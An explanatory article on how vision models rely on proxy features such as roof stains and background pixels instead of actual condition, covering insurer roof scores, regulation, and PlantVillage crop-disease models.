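# Visible Signs and Actual Condition: How Vision Models Mistake One for the Other

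## What is the difference between a visible sign and the condition it stands for?

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a judgment about it. People now use such models to judge condition, such as whether a roof is failing, a leaf is infected, a bridge is sound, or a patient has pneumonia. Condition is a physical fact about the object, and someone who can reach the object can often test it directly, by pulling on a shingle or sending a leaf to a laboratory. An image gives less information. It sometimes shows the condition itself, as when half the shingles have blown into the yard, but often it shows only things that tend to go along with the condition.

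The *underlying property* is the physical condition a judgment should be about. A *proxy feature* is a visible sign that tends to accompany that condition but is distinct from it. A dark stain on a roof, for example, is a proxy feature for failing shingles. Stained roofs may well fail more often, but a stain can sit for years on shingles that still hold. Human inspectors rely on proxy features too, mostly without harm, but this leads to errors when the sign appears without the condition or the condition without the sign.

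### How a classifier learns, and what a held-out test measures

An image classifier, the simplest kind of vision model, sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "failing" and "sound". A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each color at each point. The classifier combines these numbers using a large set of adjustable values, called weights, to produce a score for each class. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and a set of labeled pictures. A training program runs some of the pictures through the classifier, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more pictures many thousands of times.

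Nothing in this procedure refers to shingles. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of the traces that cameras leave in vision models, points out that the only objective is to reduce the error, so training will pick up any feature that helps do that.

Developers test the classifier on labeled pictures held back from training, usually chosen at random. This can expose a model that has merely memorized its training pictures, but not one that relies on stains, because a random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of roofs, cameras and weather, and the same link between stains and failure.

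*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned. People expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

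The same looseness appears in production-grade systems, including medical imaging ones, as well as in toy data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained such systems while varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The models scored about equally on held-out data but diverged on tests designed to probe particular behaviors. Even training runs that differed only in the seed could produce models with different shortcuts. Two models with the same held-out score may therefore be doing different things, and a buyer can't use that score to choose between them.

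### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders

The term "shortcut learning" in its current sense comes from that 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. They used it to group problems that researchers had been studying separately, under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic but was actually responding to his trainer's body language. The paper also includes a less famous story, which one of its authors heard from a colleague in the 1990s, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color. Rats see color poorly, and these were actually navigating by the smell of the paint.

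A *shortcut* is a proxy feature that a trained model relies on and that fails when conditions change. A set of photographs can contain misleading correlations that a particular model ignores, and these are not shortcuts for that model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats correlations as properties of the data and holds that a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on one.

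"Spurious correlation" is a less clear term. In statistics it means a correlation that is not causal but arises by chance or from a common cause. Such a correlation can still be dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase affects both. Changing the tide would not change the light, yet a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

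Very few of the 65 machine learning papers in Bell and Wang's initial sample relied on the causal definition. Across the wider literature, they found researchers objecting to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a person would use, or causes social or ethical harm. The recent surveys differ in the same way. Steinmann and colleagues define spuriousness by relevance to the task, while *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ties it to features whose links with the labels tend to change as real-world data change.

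For judging condition, instability seems the more useful criterion. If stains accompanied failure in every climate and on every kind of roof, there would be little reason to object to a model that used them. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the data that does not hold generally, whether or not a model uses it. Steinmann and colleagues insist that even a perfect correlation in the data can be spurious. The corners in the star and moon pictures are an example.

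Such links can come from the world or from how a collection was put together, and the same survey illustrates both with birds. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier that relies on the background is using a real pattern. But if all the waterbird photographs in a collection carried a photographer's signature and none of the landbird ones did, the link between signature and bird would exist only in that collection. More careful sampling would remove that link, but waterbirds would still appear more often on water.

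A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the visible sign and the property (or its label), and so links them. Age could be a confounder for roofs, because an older roof has had more years to gather stains and more years for its shingles to come loose, even if the stains don't loosen the shingles. Some machine learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, which here would be the stain. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for its causal meaning. That is sensible, because knowing what causes a link helps predict where it will fail. If age links stains to loose shingles, the link should be weaker wherever something other than age causes stains.

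### A thousand invented roofs

In an invented example, 200 of the 1,000 roofs in one region are failing and 800 are sound. Stains appear on 160 of the failing roofs and 80 of the sound ones. A second region also has 200 failing roofs, 160 of them stained, but its air is humid and 480 of its 800 sound roofs have stains.

| | Home region, stained | Home region, clean | Humid region, stained | Humid region, clean |
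|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing roofs | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Sound roofs | 80 | 720 | 480 | 320 |

Suppose a classifier has learned only the rule "stained means failing." Out of 1,000 roofs like those it was trained on, it correctly classifies 160 failing roofs and 720 sound ones, an accuracy of 88%. It flags 240 roofs as failing, and 67% of them are. An insurer might pay for such a classifier, although calling every roof sound would already be 80% accurate.

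In the humid region, the same rule correctly classifies 160 failing roofs and 320 sound ones, or 48% of all roofs. It flags 640 roofs, only 25% of which are failing. It still catches 80% of the failing roofs, as it did in its home region, but it clears only 40% of the sound ones, down from 90%.

This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. Here, only the share of sound roofs with stains changes, but that is enough to make a plausible product perform badly.

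A held-out test at home would have shown about 88% accuracy and not revealed the problem. The rule is wrong about all 120 home roofs where the stain doesn't match the condition. A tester would have seen this by scoring stained and clean roofs separately within each condition, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. This works only if somebody thinks of stains beforehand and records them, and if the test pictures include some mismatches. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) deliberately creates pictures in which the texture conflicts with the object, and gives accuracy on those pictures priority over the ordinary score.

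The more common safeguard is an *external test*, which uses data from places, devices or seasons that supplied no training data. Medical statisticians have the most practice with these tests. In their terms, internal validation shows whether a result repeats in another sample from the same population, and external validation shows whether it carries over to a different population (Alpers and Westphal, 2026, *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*). Even a careful split of a single dataset does not count as external, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls that use of the name a misnomer. According to studies that Alpers and Westphal cite, fewer than half of newly developed clinical prediction models ever get an external test, and those that do generally perform worse on it.

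Some of those drops look a lot like the roofs. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a network that was tested on a new group of older trauma patients. It found 86% of true cases, against 85% before, but the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the review suggests older anatomy or scan quality as possible causes, and either could be right. A drop on an external test shows that something changed. To find out what, *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, recommends comparing the two groups of patients on factors such as case mix, measurement methods and the definition of the outcome.

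A score that doesn't drop in an external test can also mislead, because the test exposes a shortcut only where the link between the sign and the condition no longer holds. If the testers had tried the stain rule in another dry region, it might have scored 88% again.

### Three faults that look alike

So far, the error has come from the model, which relied on stains when better evidence was available. A wrong judgment about condition can also come from the labels or the image, and accuracy alone does not show which of the three caused it.

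The model is at fault when the photographs clearly show lifted shingles and the labels come from people who climbed up and pulled on them, but the classifier still relies on stains. The training data or the training method then needs to change. For instance, the training set could include more stained roofs that are sound and more clean roofs that are failing, so that relying on stains no longer works. Another 10,000 pictures with the home region's proportions would leave stains as predictive as before.

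Now suppose that nobody climbed up, and a labeler working from the photographs marked every stained roof as failing. The stain rule then agrees with the labels 100% of the time. This also holds in the humid region if the same labeler works there, so the rule passes the external test too. Yet it is wrong about the physical condition of 120 roofs in the home region and 520 in the humid one. A perfect learner would do no better, because the labels record appearance. Such a label is a *label proxy*, meaning that it records an appearance or an opinion instead of a measurement of the underlying property. Fixing the problem requires a *reference measurement*, a direct test such as the pull on the shingle, for at least some of the roofs, and no change to the model can substitute for it.

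Datasets often label condition by appearance because appearance is easy to check. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting data-center hardware from photographs, includes a label for each item's condition. A vision-language model (a general model that takes images and text and answers in text) assigned the training labels from the pictures, and human annotators confirmed or corrected the test labels, also from pictures. A drive with a dead motor and a spotless case could easily be labeled good this way. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a benchmark on the stages of visible processes, explicitly required annotators to use only evidence visible in the image and to leave out any hidden past states they inferred. That rule is reasonable for testing perception but would be a poor one for testing whether a roof will hold.

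Checks on label quality tend to miss cases where annotators mistake a sign for the condition, because most of these checks measure agreement. Two inspectors who both take stains for failure will agree with each other. On 120 examples that two people labeled for *Seeing is not Enough*, the pairs agreed 86% of the time, which is respectable. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree while all applying the same flawed assumption.

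The remaining fault lies in the image. Imagine 100 roofs that look alike in photographs, though the adhesive under the shingles has failed on 30 of them without changing the surface. (These numbers are invented too.) Even with correct labels and flawless training, a model that must call each roof sound or loose can do no better than to call all 100 sound and be wrong about 30. That 30% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate achievable with a given kind of input. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes a case in which people labeled ordinary snapshots that had been shrunk. The task was harder and their labels were less certain, because the smaller pictures held less information about the objects. A model can still usefully report that each of the 100 roofs has a 30% chance of being loose, but to identify which 30 are,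 it needs another input, such as data from a different sensor or the results of checking the shingles by hand.

Harvey and colleagues draw a related distinction for human annotators, between instructions that leave the answer open and data that do not contain it. They cite a 2025 study in which managers often treated any low agreement as annotator error and rejected large numbers of annotators without pay. But if the pictures do not contain the answer, new annotators will disagree just as much.

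The faults can also occur together. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink seems to be the wrong feature to rely on, but it may also have carried information missing from the photograph, since the doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. Removing the ink from the training pictures would end the model's reliance on it, but the remaining pixels might not be enough to determine whether a lesion is cancerous.

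## Can a photograph from above show whether a roof is failing?

A photograph from above may show missing shingles, a tarp or a pool of standing water, but it doesn't show the strips of adhesive hidden between the remaining shingles, which largely determine whether they will stay on in a storm. To help decide whom to insure and at what price, American insurers now use roof scores that computer models produce from aerial photographs. In several of these scores, dark stains count as a sign of poor condition.

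### What holds a shingle down

Asphalt shingles cover almost 75% of single-family homes in the United States, according to Giammanco, Weston and Pogorzelski (2023), in *Cedar Rapids, Iowa and the 2020 Midwest Derecho*, a storm study from an insurers' research institute. The shingles come in strips about three feet long, and an ordinary house may have 4,000 of them. Roofers nail the strips down in overlapping rows, so only the lowest five inches or so of each row shows. The nails go in higher up, where the next row covers them. A line of bitumen-based adhesive, called the sealant strip, holds the lower edge down. It bonds to the row beneath once the sun's heat has softened it.

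Wind passing over a roof pulls up on the shingles, and the sealant strip transfers that force to the row below. If part of the strip detaches, wind can also enter the gap and push from underneath, so the shingle is under more force with less sealant holding it down. Standard wind ratings apply only to new shingles with the sealant fully bonded.

Dixon, Prevatt and colleagues at the University of Florida checked this bond by hand on 27 Florida roofs for their 2013 paper, *The Unsealing of Naturally Aged Asphalt Shingles*. They knew the ages of 22 of the roofs. They pressed gently upward on the edge of each shingle with their fingertips, and an unsealed shingle lifted with almost no resistance. They counted a strip as unsealed if it had come loose along at least two continuous inches.

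| Roof age | Number of roofs | Average share of strips unsealed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 years | 6 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 7–13 years | 9 | 11.8% | 14 |
| 14–20 years | 7 | 29.6% | 28 |

Both older groups had significantly more unsealed strips than the youngest group, though the difference between the two older groups could be chance. Roofs within each older group also varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. One 20-year-old roof had more than 79% of its strips unsealed, so the other six in its group must have averaged about 21%. Knowing a roof's exact age would therefore have given an inspector only a rough idea of how well it was sealed.

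On 70% of the roofs, the loose spots formed vertical or diagonal lines that matched the way the roofer had laid the shingles. Each strip sticks to two strips in the row below, which shift relative to each other as the roof heats and cools. Dixon and colleagues think that years of this movement tear the sealant apart from within. Giammanco and colleagues report that a shingle's temperature can vary by more than 100°F in a day, and by 50°F within minutes when a cloud passes. The folded cap shingles along ridges came loose on roofs of every age, probably because many had never bonded well.

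Older roofs also do worse in actual storms. In *Effects of Roof Age on Asphalt Shingle Performance During High Wind Events*, a study released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Mohamed, Kovar and colleagues (2026) compared roofs that had faced similar winds in Hurricane Laura in 2020. They estimated damage from aerial photographs, and age from the damage Hurricane Rita had done in 2005 or, for newer houses, from the year of construction. Damage rose notably at around eight years. They caution that this is a breakpoint in their data, not a general threshold, and that further work needs to separate age from confounders such as construction quality and maintenance. In the Iowa windstorm that Giammanco and colleagues studied, about 25% of roofs more than ten years old had visible damage, compared with 5% of those three to six years old.

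A photograph could therefore help indirectly, if you can tell a roof's age from its appearance. The bond itself is hidden, and a failed sealant strip doesn't darken the shingle above it. The Florida team marked loose shingles with colored tape so the patterns would show in photographs. Resolution is also a limit. In the Iowa photographs, each pixel covered about 15 centimeters of roof, more than the visible height of a row of shingles. That was detailed enough to map damage after the storm, but not to show single shingles missing from a ridge.

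Even a new roof can have loose shingles. Giammanco and colleagues found some damage on roofs less than two years old, and suggest that shingles laid in the colder months may not have warmed up enough to seal. Such a roof would look intact from above. If two roofs look alike but the shingles have sealed on only one, better labels and training won't help a model tell them apart, so someone has to check the shingles.

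### What the dark streaks are

The black streaks on many American roofs are living growth. The Asphalt Roofing Manufacturers Association (ARMA) names *Gloeocapsa magma* as probably the most common cause. The trade calls it an alga, but it is a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic bacterium. It drifts through the air, settles on roofs and produces pigments that slowly turn a pale roof brown or black. It is most widespread along the Gulf Coast and the Northwest and Eastern seaboards, and grows especially well in warm, humid air.

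How streaked a roof looks also depends on the shingles. ARMA notes that the growth is easy to see on light-colored roofs and much harder to see on dark ones. Some shingles also contain copper, which inhibits the growth. An old roof with dark or copper-treated shingles could therefore look clean even though its sealant is failing, and a pale roof in Florida could be covered in streaks with all its shingles still firmly attached.

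It is less clear whether the streaks do any harm. ARMA (2003) called the discoloration "an aesthetic irritant". A trade article from IIBEC (2007), an association of building consultants, described the harm to roofs as unproven, though it said dark stains might warm a building and raise its cooling costs. Verisk, an insurance data company, says moss and algae push under asphalt shingles and eat away at them. Both sides have a commercial interest, since ARMA's members make the shingles that streak and Verisk sells roof scores. The Florida survey reports no comparison of stained and clean roofs, so it can't settle the matter. Streaks may still be more common on older or shaded roofs, and so on roofs that fail, but neither side offers a measurement showing that streaks weaken the bond.

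Moss is a different organism, and the worry about it is more plausible. Oregon State University's *Should mosses be removed from rooftops?* explains that moss may hold moisture against the roof and loosen shingles by growing under their edges. Roofing professionals also say that its root-like threads widen small cracks. But the university describes scientific study of the subject as very sparse, and mentions homeowners who think moss protects their cedar shingles from the sun. ARMA warns against confusing moss with algae. Moss usually discolors only patches of a roof, while algae can darken it evenly or in long streaks. A model that labels both "growth" would lose this distinction.

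### How companies turn photographs into scores

CAPE Analytics, owned by the financial data company Moody's, sells one of the most widely used scores, the Roof Condition Rating. CAPE Analytics (2025) reports that more than 100 insurers have adopted the rating, which is now in its fifth version. A model uses photographs taken from directly overhead to rate each roof Severe, Poor, Fair, Good or Excellent. The insurer also receives a confidence score and "reason codes", which list the visible defects behind the rating, such as tarps, standing water, patches, missing material or streaks.

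CAPE Analytics' *The Definitive Guide to Roof Condition for Property Insurers* gives the classes fixed definitions based on visible defects. Severe roofs typically have degraded material or a tarp, while Excellent roofs have few or no visible stains, repairs or cosmetic defects. A heavily streaked roof would therefore usually fall short of Excellent even if tests showed that every shingle was tight. If the training labels follow these definitions, they are proxies for actual condition, and a model that marks down streaked roofs is working as intended.

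Streaks played a large part in an earlier version of the rating. CAPE Analytics' *CAPE Roof Condition Reason Codes Provide Greater Transparency Into Underlying Rating Characteristics* (2022) reports that streaking often comes from black algae. The most common combination of defects was streaking with discoloration on roofs rated Poor, and degraded material with discoloration on roofs rated Severe. More than half of all American roofs had some discoloration, so discoloration alone could hardly identify the bad ones. The page also lists "poor sealing" among the kinds of material degradation the model checks for. The model may detect a lifted edge or an open seam, but not a shingle that has come unstuck and still lies flat.

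CAPE has addressed at least one case where a roof can look worse than it is. According to its guide, dirt often discolors flat membrane roofs right after roofers finish them, and the company tuned its latest release to rate such roofs more accurately.

Verisk's competing Roof Condition Score also runs from 1 to 5 and counts algae staining, missing material and pooled water as signs of wear. Verisk suggests that an insurer that detects discoloration on a shaded hillside house might reject the risk, order an inspection, or ask the owner to fix the problem.

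Other vendors also factor stains into their scores, though not necessarily heavily. On a sample sheet for Betterview's *Roof Condition Score*, staining over 20% of a roof has a low impact on the score, while worn shingles over only 5% have a high impact. Nearmap, an aerial imaging company, also includes staining, but describes its score as guidance that may need support from other sources.

### What the claims data show

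The best argument for these scores is that a stain could help insurers predict which houses will cost them money even if it causes no damage, because it goes along with age or neglect. Such a sign might even be more useful than insurers' records. CAPE cites an analysis by the property data company BuildFax, which found that homeowners understated their roof's age by more than five years in about two-thirds of cases. CAPE says its rating predicts losses better than the ages that owners and agents report. That is useful, but it is not a hard test when the reported ages are so inaccurate.

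The largest study is a white paper by the vendor itself, CAPE Analytics' *CAPE Roof Condition Rating*, which draws on 20 million records of insured properties and 700,000 claims. Its main measure is the *loss ratio*, the amount an insurer pays in claims divided by the premiums it earns on the same policies. For wind, CAPE found that the loss ratio was four times as high on roofs rated Severe as on those rated Excellent. For all causes of loss together, it was 49% higher. The smaller gap makes sense, since a roof's condition has little to do with a kitchen fire or a burst pipe.

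A fourfold difference is large, and if it holds up, the rating is informative about groups of houses. But the main comparison is between the two ends of the scale, and it doesn't separate roofs that have only streaks from roofs with missing shingles. Severe roofs often have degraded material.

Loss ratios also depend on premiums. In an earlier preliminary study, CAPE Analytics' *New Risk Signals Improve Insight into Roof Claim Potential* (2018), Poor and Severe roofs cost 27% more in claims than the average roof. They also accounted for 4% of premiums but 11% of losses, so their loss ratio was nearly three times the average. Both figures can be right only if these houses made up about 9% of the portfolio and paid less than half the average premium. In that case, low premiums would explain most of their high loss ratio, and could also explain part of the fourfold figure for wind.

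In the 2018 study, CAPE rated roofs from photographs taken before any claim, but it could not rate some of them, typically because trees hid the roof. These houses had 15% more claims than average, and their claims were 23% more expensive. For houses with roofs rated Poor or Severe, the figures were 16% and 10%. The houses CAPE could not rate therefore cost more in claims than the ones with the worst ratings. Overhanging trees may well be dangerous in themselves, but whatever the reason, something in a photograph can predict claims without showing the roof's condition.

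A score can rank roofs by risk very well without showing whether a particular roof will have a claim. Suppose that 2% of the best-rated roofs and 8% of the worst-rated ones have a claim each year. Among 1,000 roofs of each kind, an insurer would expect 20 claims from the first group and 80 from the second. It would be reasonable to charge the second group more. Dropping all 1,000 owners in that group would avoid the 80 claims, but 920 of those owners would have had no claim that year.

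A year without a claim doesn't prove that a roof is sound, since there may have been no storm. If the rates stayed the same and each year were independent, about 57% of the worst-rated roofs would have at least one claim within ten years, compared with 18% of the best-rated. Claims can't replace testing the bond, because they record only what a storm did and what an owner reported.

The group average can also hide which signs matter. Suppose half of those 1,000 worst-rated roofs have only streaks and the same 2% claim rate as the best-rated roofs, while the other half have missing shingles and a 14% claim rate. The total is still 80 claims, so the study's result would be the same even though streaks didn't predict claims.

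### What happened to some homeowners in Texas

KUT News' *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* (2025) investigated how Texas insurers use aerial photographs to decide whether to renew policies. Homeowners had filed at least a dozen complaints with the state since 2023, and KUT, an Austin radio station, reviewed six detailed case files. The cases show that these decisions go wrong in different ways, but the group is too small and self-selected to show how often.

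In 2023 State Farm seems to have mistaken a dirty roof for a failing one. It told a homeowner near Galveston that it would not renew the policy unless the owner replaced the roof, but a roofing company that looked at the roof said it only needed a thorough scrubbing. (ARMA advises against scrubbing, which can loosen the mineral granules on the shingles.) The owner repeatedly asked for the report and photographs, and State Farm said it didn't have to provide inspection reports. It agreed to renew once the state got involved. State Farm's filings name CAPE as its source of aerial photographs and analysis, but KUT does not report whether a model, an employee or both judged this roof.

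In another case that year, Nationwide refused to renew a policy in Austin because the roof appeared to be in poor condition, with discoloration that might be algae. The roof was a year old. Nationwide later told the state that an employee had looked at the wrong aerial report, and that the correct one would not have led to any action. Even a perfect model would not have prevented this error, because the report showed the wrong roof. It is unclear whether it showed the same house before it got its new roof or a different house.

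*Insurance companies using aerial imagery to determine if they'll renew home coverage*, McGlinchy's broadcast on the same investigation, includes an interview with Alaina Callahan, who lives outside Houston. Her insurer demanded a new roof when hers was five years old and, by her account, in good condition. She never got to see the photographs, so neither she nor anyone else outside the company could tell whether the problem was a stain, an old picture or actual damage.

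KUT found a CAPE manual, apparently for an older version of the rating, that an insurer had filed with the state in 2024. The manual describes the rating as a low-cost alternative to in-person inspection, but acknowledges that an inspection can give a more detailed picture of minor defects and is certain to reflect the roof's current condition.

These cases are evidence that insurers have acted on stains, but they don't show how any model uses them. There appears to be no independent public test of whether CAPE's, Verisk's or any other commercial model relies on stains as a shortcut. The vendors' descriptions establish that stains count toward the scores, but not how much a rating would change if the same shingles had no streaks. Testing this would require streaked and clean roofs that someone has checked by hand. The Florida survey shows that such checks are feasible but slow.

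### What state regulators allow

Regulators have mostly set rules for what insurers may conclude from a photograph, rather than for the models themselves. In 2024 the Connecticut Insurance Department reviewed complaints and the related photographs, and found that insurers had cited natural discoloration and streaks as grounds for dropping customers. Its March notice, *Underwriting Action Based on Roof Condition and Use of Aerial Imagery* (2024), prohibits this. To refuse renewal, an insurer must have evidence of material damage or degradation, meaning something that makes a loss more likely. Standing water, incomplete patches and tarps generally qualify. If a photograph doesn't show material damage unequivocally, the department suggests a physical inspection or a report from a licensed contractor.

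The Connecticut Insurance Department's consumer advisory *Understanding How Insurance Companies Evaluate Roof Risk* (2026) lists moss buildup, along with missing and lifted shingles, among the things insurers may consider. It also says that many insurers set age limits for asphalt roofs, commonly between 15 and 20 years. The Florida survey suggests that age is a better-supported sign of loose shingles than streaks are, although an age limit will also exclude some roofs whose shingles are firmly stuck down.

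Other states have drawn a similar distinction. Insurance Journal reported in 2024 that Pennsylvania's regulator had received complaints in which the photographs showed only discoloration or other cosmetic issues, and had reminded insurers to confirm damage with a physical inspection. The commissioner said that the structure of the home was barely identifiable in some of the pictures. New Hampshire acted after complaints about "mistakenly identified roof conditions", according to Insurance Journal's *New Hampshire Regulates Use of Technology in Auto Claims, Property Underwriting* (2025). Maryland worded its rule more cautiously. Maryland Insurance Administration's *Cancellations, Nonrenewals, and Claim Denials Based on Satellite and Aerial Imagery* (2025) says that streaks "may not be sufficient" on their own. It adds that the insurer must justify its decision if a homeowner contests it at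 a hearing.

Kentucky's March 2026 bulletin on aerial images is among the more detailed. As the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 summarizes it, an insurer cannot cancel, refuse renewal or deny a claim on satellite images alone. It may rely on photographs from a drone or aircraft if they clearly show the problem, are dated within the past twelve months and come with a written summary of what is wrong. Streaks and discoloration are not enough by themselves. If a homeowner complains, the insurer may have to produce independent confirmation of the problem.

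Old photographs cause a separate error, and states set different limits on their age. Rhode Island allows photographs up to 15 months old, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). The Indiana Code (2026) allows 24 months where aerial images are the only reason for refusing renewal. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation also treats 24 months as the limit in most cases, according to *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers* (2026). Under a 24-month limit, a photograph of the old roof can still count against a house whose owner replaced it a year ago. Vermont requires insurers to give owners a chance to correct the record.

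Owners can do that only if they know what the insurer saw. Indiana requires insurers to explain in renewal refusals of this kind how to request copies of the images, and Vermont requires insurers to supply copies on request. According to a bulletin from the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance (2026), an insurer commits an unfair practice if it uses aerial images in denying a claim or making a settlement offer and doesn't give the policyholder copies.

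The rules on streaks mainly concern cancellations and refusals to renew, but a streak can still affect a homeowner's premium. Vermont's bulletin notes that insurers have used roof scores to set premiums, and CAPE reports that regulators in 40 states have approved its rating for that purpose. *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026), written by lawyers for Carrier Management, points out that insurers remain responsible for the models they buy and that regulators expect filed rules to disclose how images affect rates. Connecticut approves underwriting guidelines if they are "reasonably predictive of future loss". A score that counts streaks might well meet that standard across thousands of houses, even though the same department won't accept streaks as grounds for dropping an individual house.

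## What did crop disease models with 99% accuracy learn?

Outsiders can test crop disease models more easily than commercial roof scores, because much of the research uses a public collection of leaf photographs called PlantVillage. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) cites a survey in which 67 of 160 studies used it. Models trained on PlantVillage often score above 98% on held-out pictures, but much of the information they need for that score may have little to do with disease.

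### How technicians photographed the leaves

*An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) released the pictures to help developers build phone apps for farmers who have no plant pathologist nearby. The collection holds about 54,300 pictures in 38 classes. Each class pairs one of 14 crops with one of 26 diseases or with "healthy".

Two technicians took most of the pictures at American agricultural research stations. They picked leaves from field trials in which the crop had a single disease, laid each leaf on gray or black paper, and photographed it outdoors four to seven times, turning it between shots. They deliberately worked in both sun and cloud. They then cropped out much of the paper and rotated the images so that every leaf tip pointed up.

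The disease labels are fairly reliable. Plant pathologists diagnosed the plants in the field, and in many cases had infected them themselves, which is much better evidence than a diagnosis from a photograph. The "healthy" label is weaker because it covers leaves with no visible disease, which could include infected leaves that had no symptoms yet.

The bigger problem is probably the single-disease trials. If the technicians photographed one trial in an afternoon, every leaf in that class got the same paper, weather and camera settings, and the next class got different ones. Differences between classes that come from the camera, light, place or photographer are known as *capture bias*. Hughes and Salathé don't list which classes shared a session, so this is an inference, but others who worked with the pictures noticed traces of it. *Meta-Album* (2023), which repackaged PlantVillage with other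 collections, describes gray backgrounds for every class except corn common rust, which has a black one, so a model could identify that disease from the background alone.

A model can also get many of the pictures right by recognizing the crop instead of the disease. Every orange-tree leaf in the collection has citrus greening and every squash leaf has powdery mildew, while all the blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves are healthy. Those five crops make up 26% of the pictures. A model that could only tell orange-tree leaves from other leaves would get all 5,507 orange pictures right, but it would also diagnose citrus greening in healthy orange trees.

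### From 99% to 31%

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) reported the best-known PlantVillage result in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*. They trained two network designs that were standard at the time and reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out pictures. Worried that the networks might be picking up the lighting or the equipment, they also made grayscale copies of the pictures and copies with the background removed. The best networks still scored 98.0% on the grayscale pictures and 99.2% on the leaves without backgrounds.

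They also tried to keep all pictures of the same leaf together, in either the training set or the test set. They could do this for only 41,112 pictures, because they had no record of which of the other 13,000 or so showed the same leaf. Some test leaves may therefore also have been in the training set, photographed from another angle.

Mohanty and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures from elsewhere. They collected 121 from one source and 119 from another, using Bing's image search and a library of agricultural photographs, and checked them by eye. Accuracy fell to 31.4% on one set and 31.7% on the other. Random guessing among 38 classes would average 2.6%, so the networks had learned something that carried over to the new pictures. Farmers know which crop they planted, and when the researchers supplied that information, accuracy rose to 48% and 55%, though random guessing would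 then have scored 23% and 31%. These figures may overstate the networks' accuracy, since they come from whichever network did best on each set.

The best network on the first set had trained on leaves with the background already cut out, so gray paper can't fully explain the drop. Unfamiliar backgrounds in the new pictures may still have caused errors. The new pictures also differed in light, viewing angle and stage of disease, among other things. Mohanty and colleagues concluded that more numerous and varied pictures would be enough to raise accuracy substantially.

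### Eight pixels of background

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, doubted that and tested it using only eight pixels from each picture, one at each corner and one at the middle of each side. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to predict the class from those pixels and was right 49.0% of the time.

As a control, Noyan did the same with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits centered on a plain background. Accuracy was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the method is unlikely to produce high scores by itself.

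There are three reasons to discount the 49% somewhat, though together they come nowhere near explaining it away. Some PlantVillage classes are much larger than others, so a program that always answered "orange with citrus greening" would score about 10%, which is a fairer baseline than 2.6%. The technicians photographed corn and squash leaves in sections because they were too big for the frame, so some of the eight pixels in those pictures probably fall on leaf, but the two crops make up only about a tenth of the collection. Noyan also split the pictures at random and mentions no attempt to keep all pictures of a leaf on the same side of the split, so the forest may partly have matched test pictures to other shots of the same leaf on the same paper. That would still be capture bias, but it might predict the class less well for a leaf from a new session.

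Noyan then tested whether cutting out the background solves the problem. The camera and the light affect the leaf as well as the paper behind it, so traces of the photo session should remain on the leaf. Noyan trained a random forest on only one number per picture, a measure of how blurred it was. The forest scored 11.7% using the blur of the whole picture, 10.8% using only the background and 10.0% using only the leaf. Noyan concluded that removing the background had not removed the bias.

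The reasoning is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. A score of 10.0% is no better than always naming the largest class, though it is about twice what a program would get by guessing classes in proportion to their size, so there may be some signal. But blur measured on a leaf might also reflect the disease, because spots add sharp edges to a smooth surface. Mohanty and colleagues found color casts that were very strong in some parts of the collection, and these seem better evidence that the session also affects how the leaf looks in the photo.

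The eight-pixel test shows a spurious correlation, in which the background reveals a good deal about the class, but it doesn't show whether a network that can see the whole leaf uses the background as a shortcut. Noyan also pointed out that adding pictures can make the problem worse. One well-known extension of PlantVillage has 58 classes, of which 28 contain only laboratory pictures and 18 contain only field pictures. A network can rule out many wrong answers in this dataset just by telling laboratory pictures from field pictures.

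### Whole leaves, cut-out leaves and empty backgrounds

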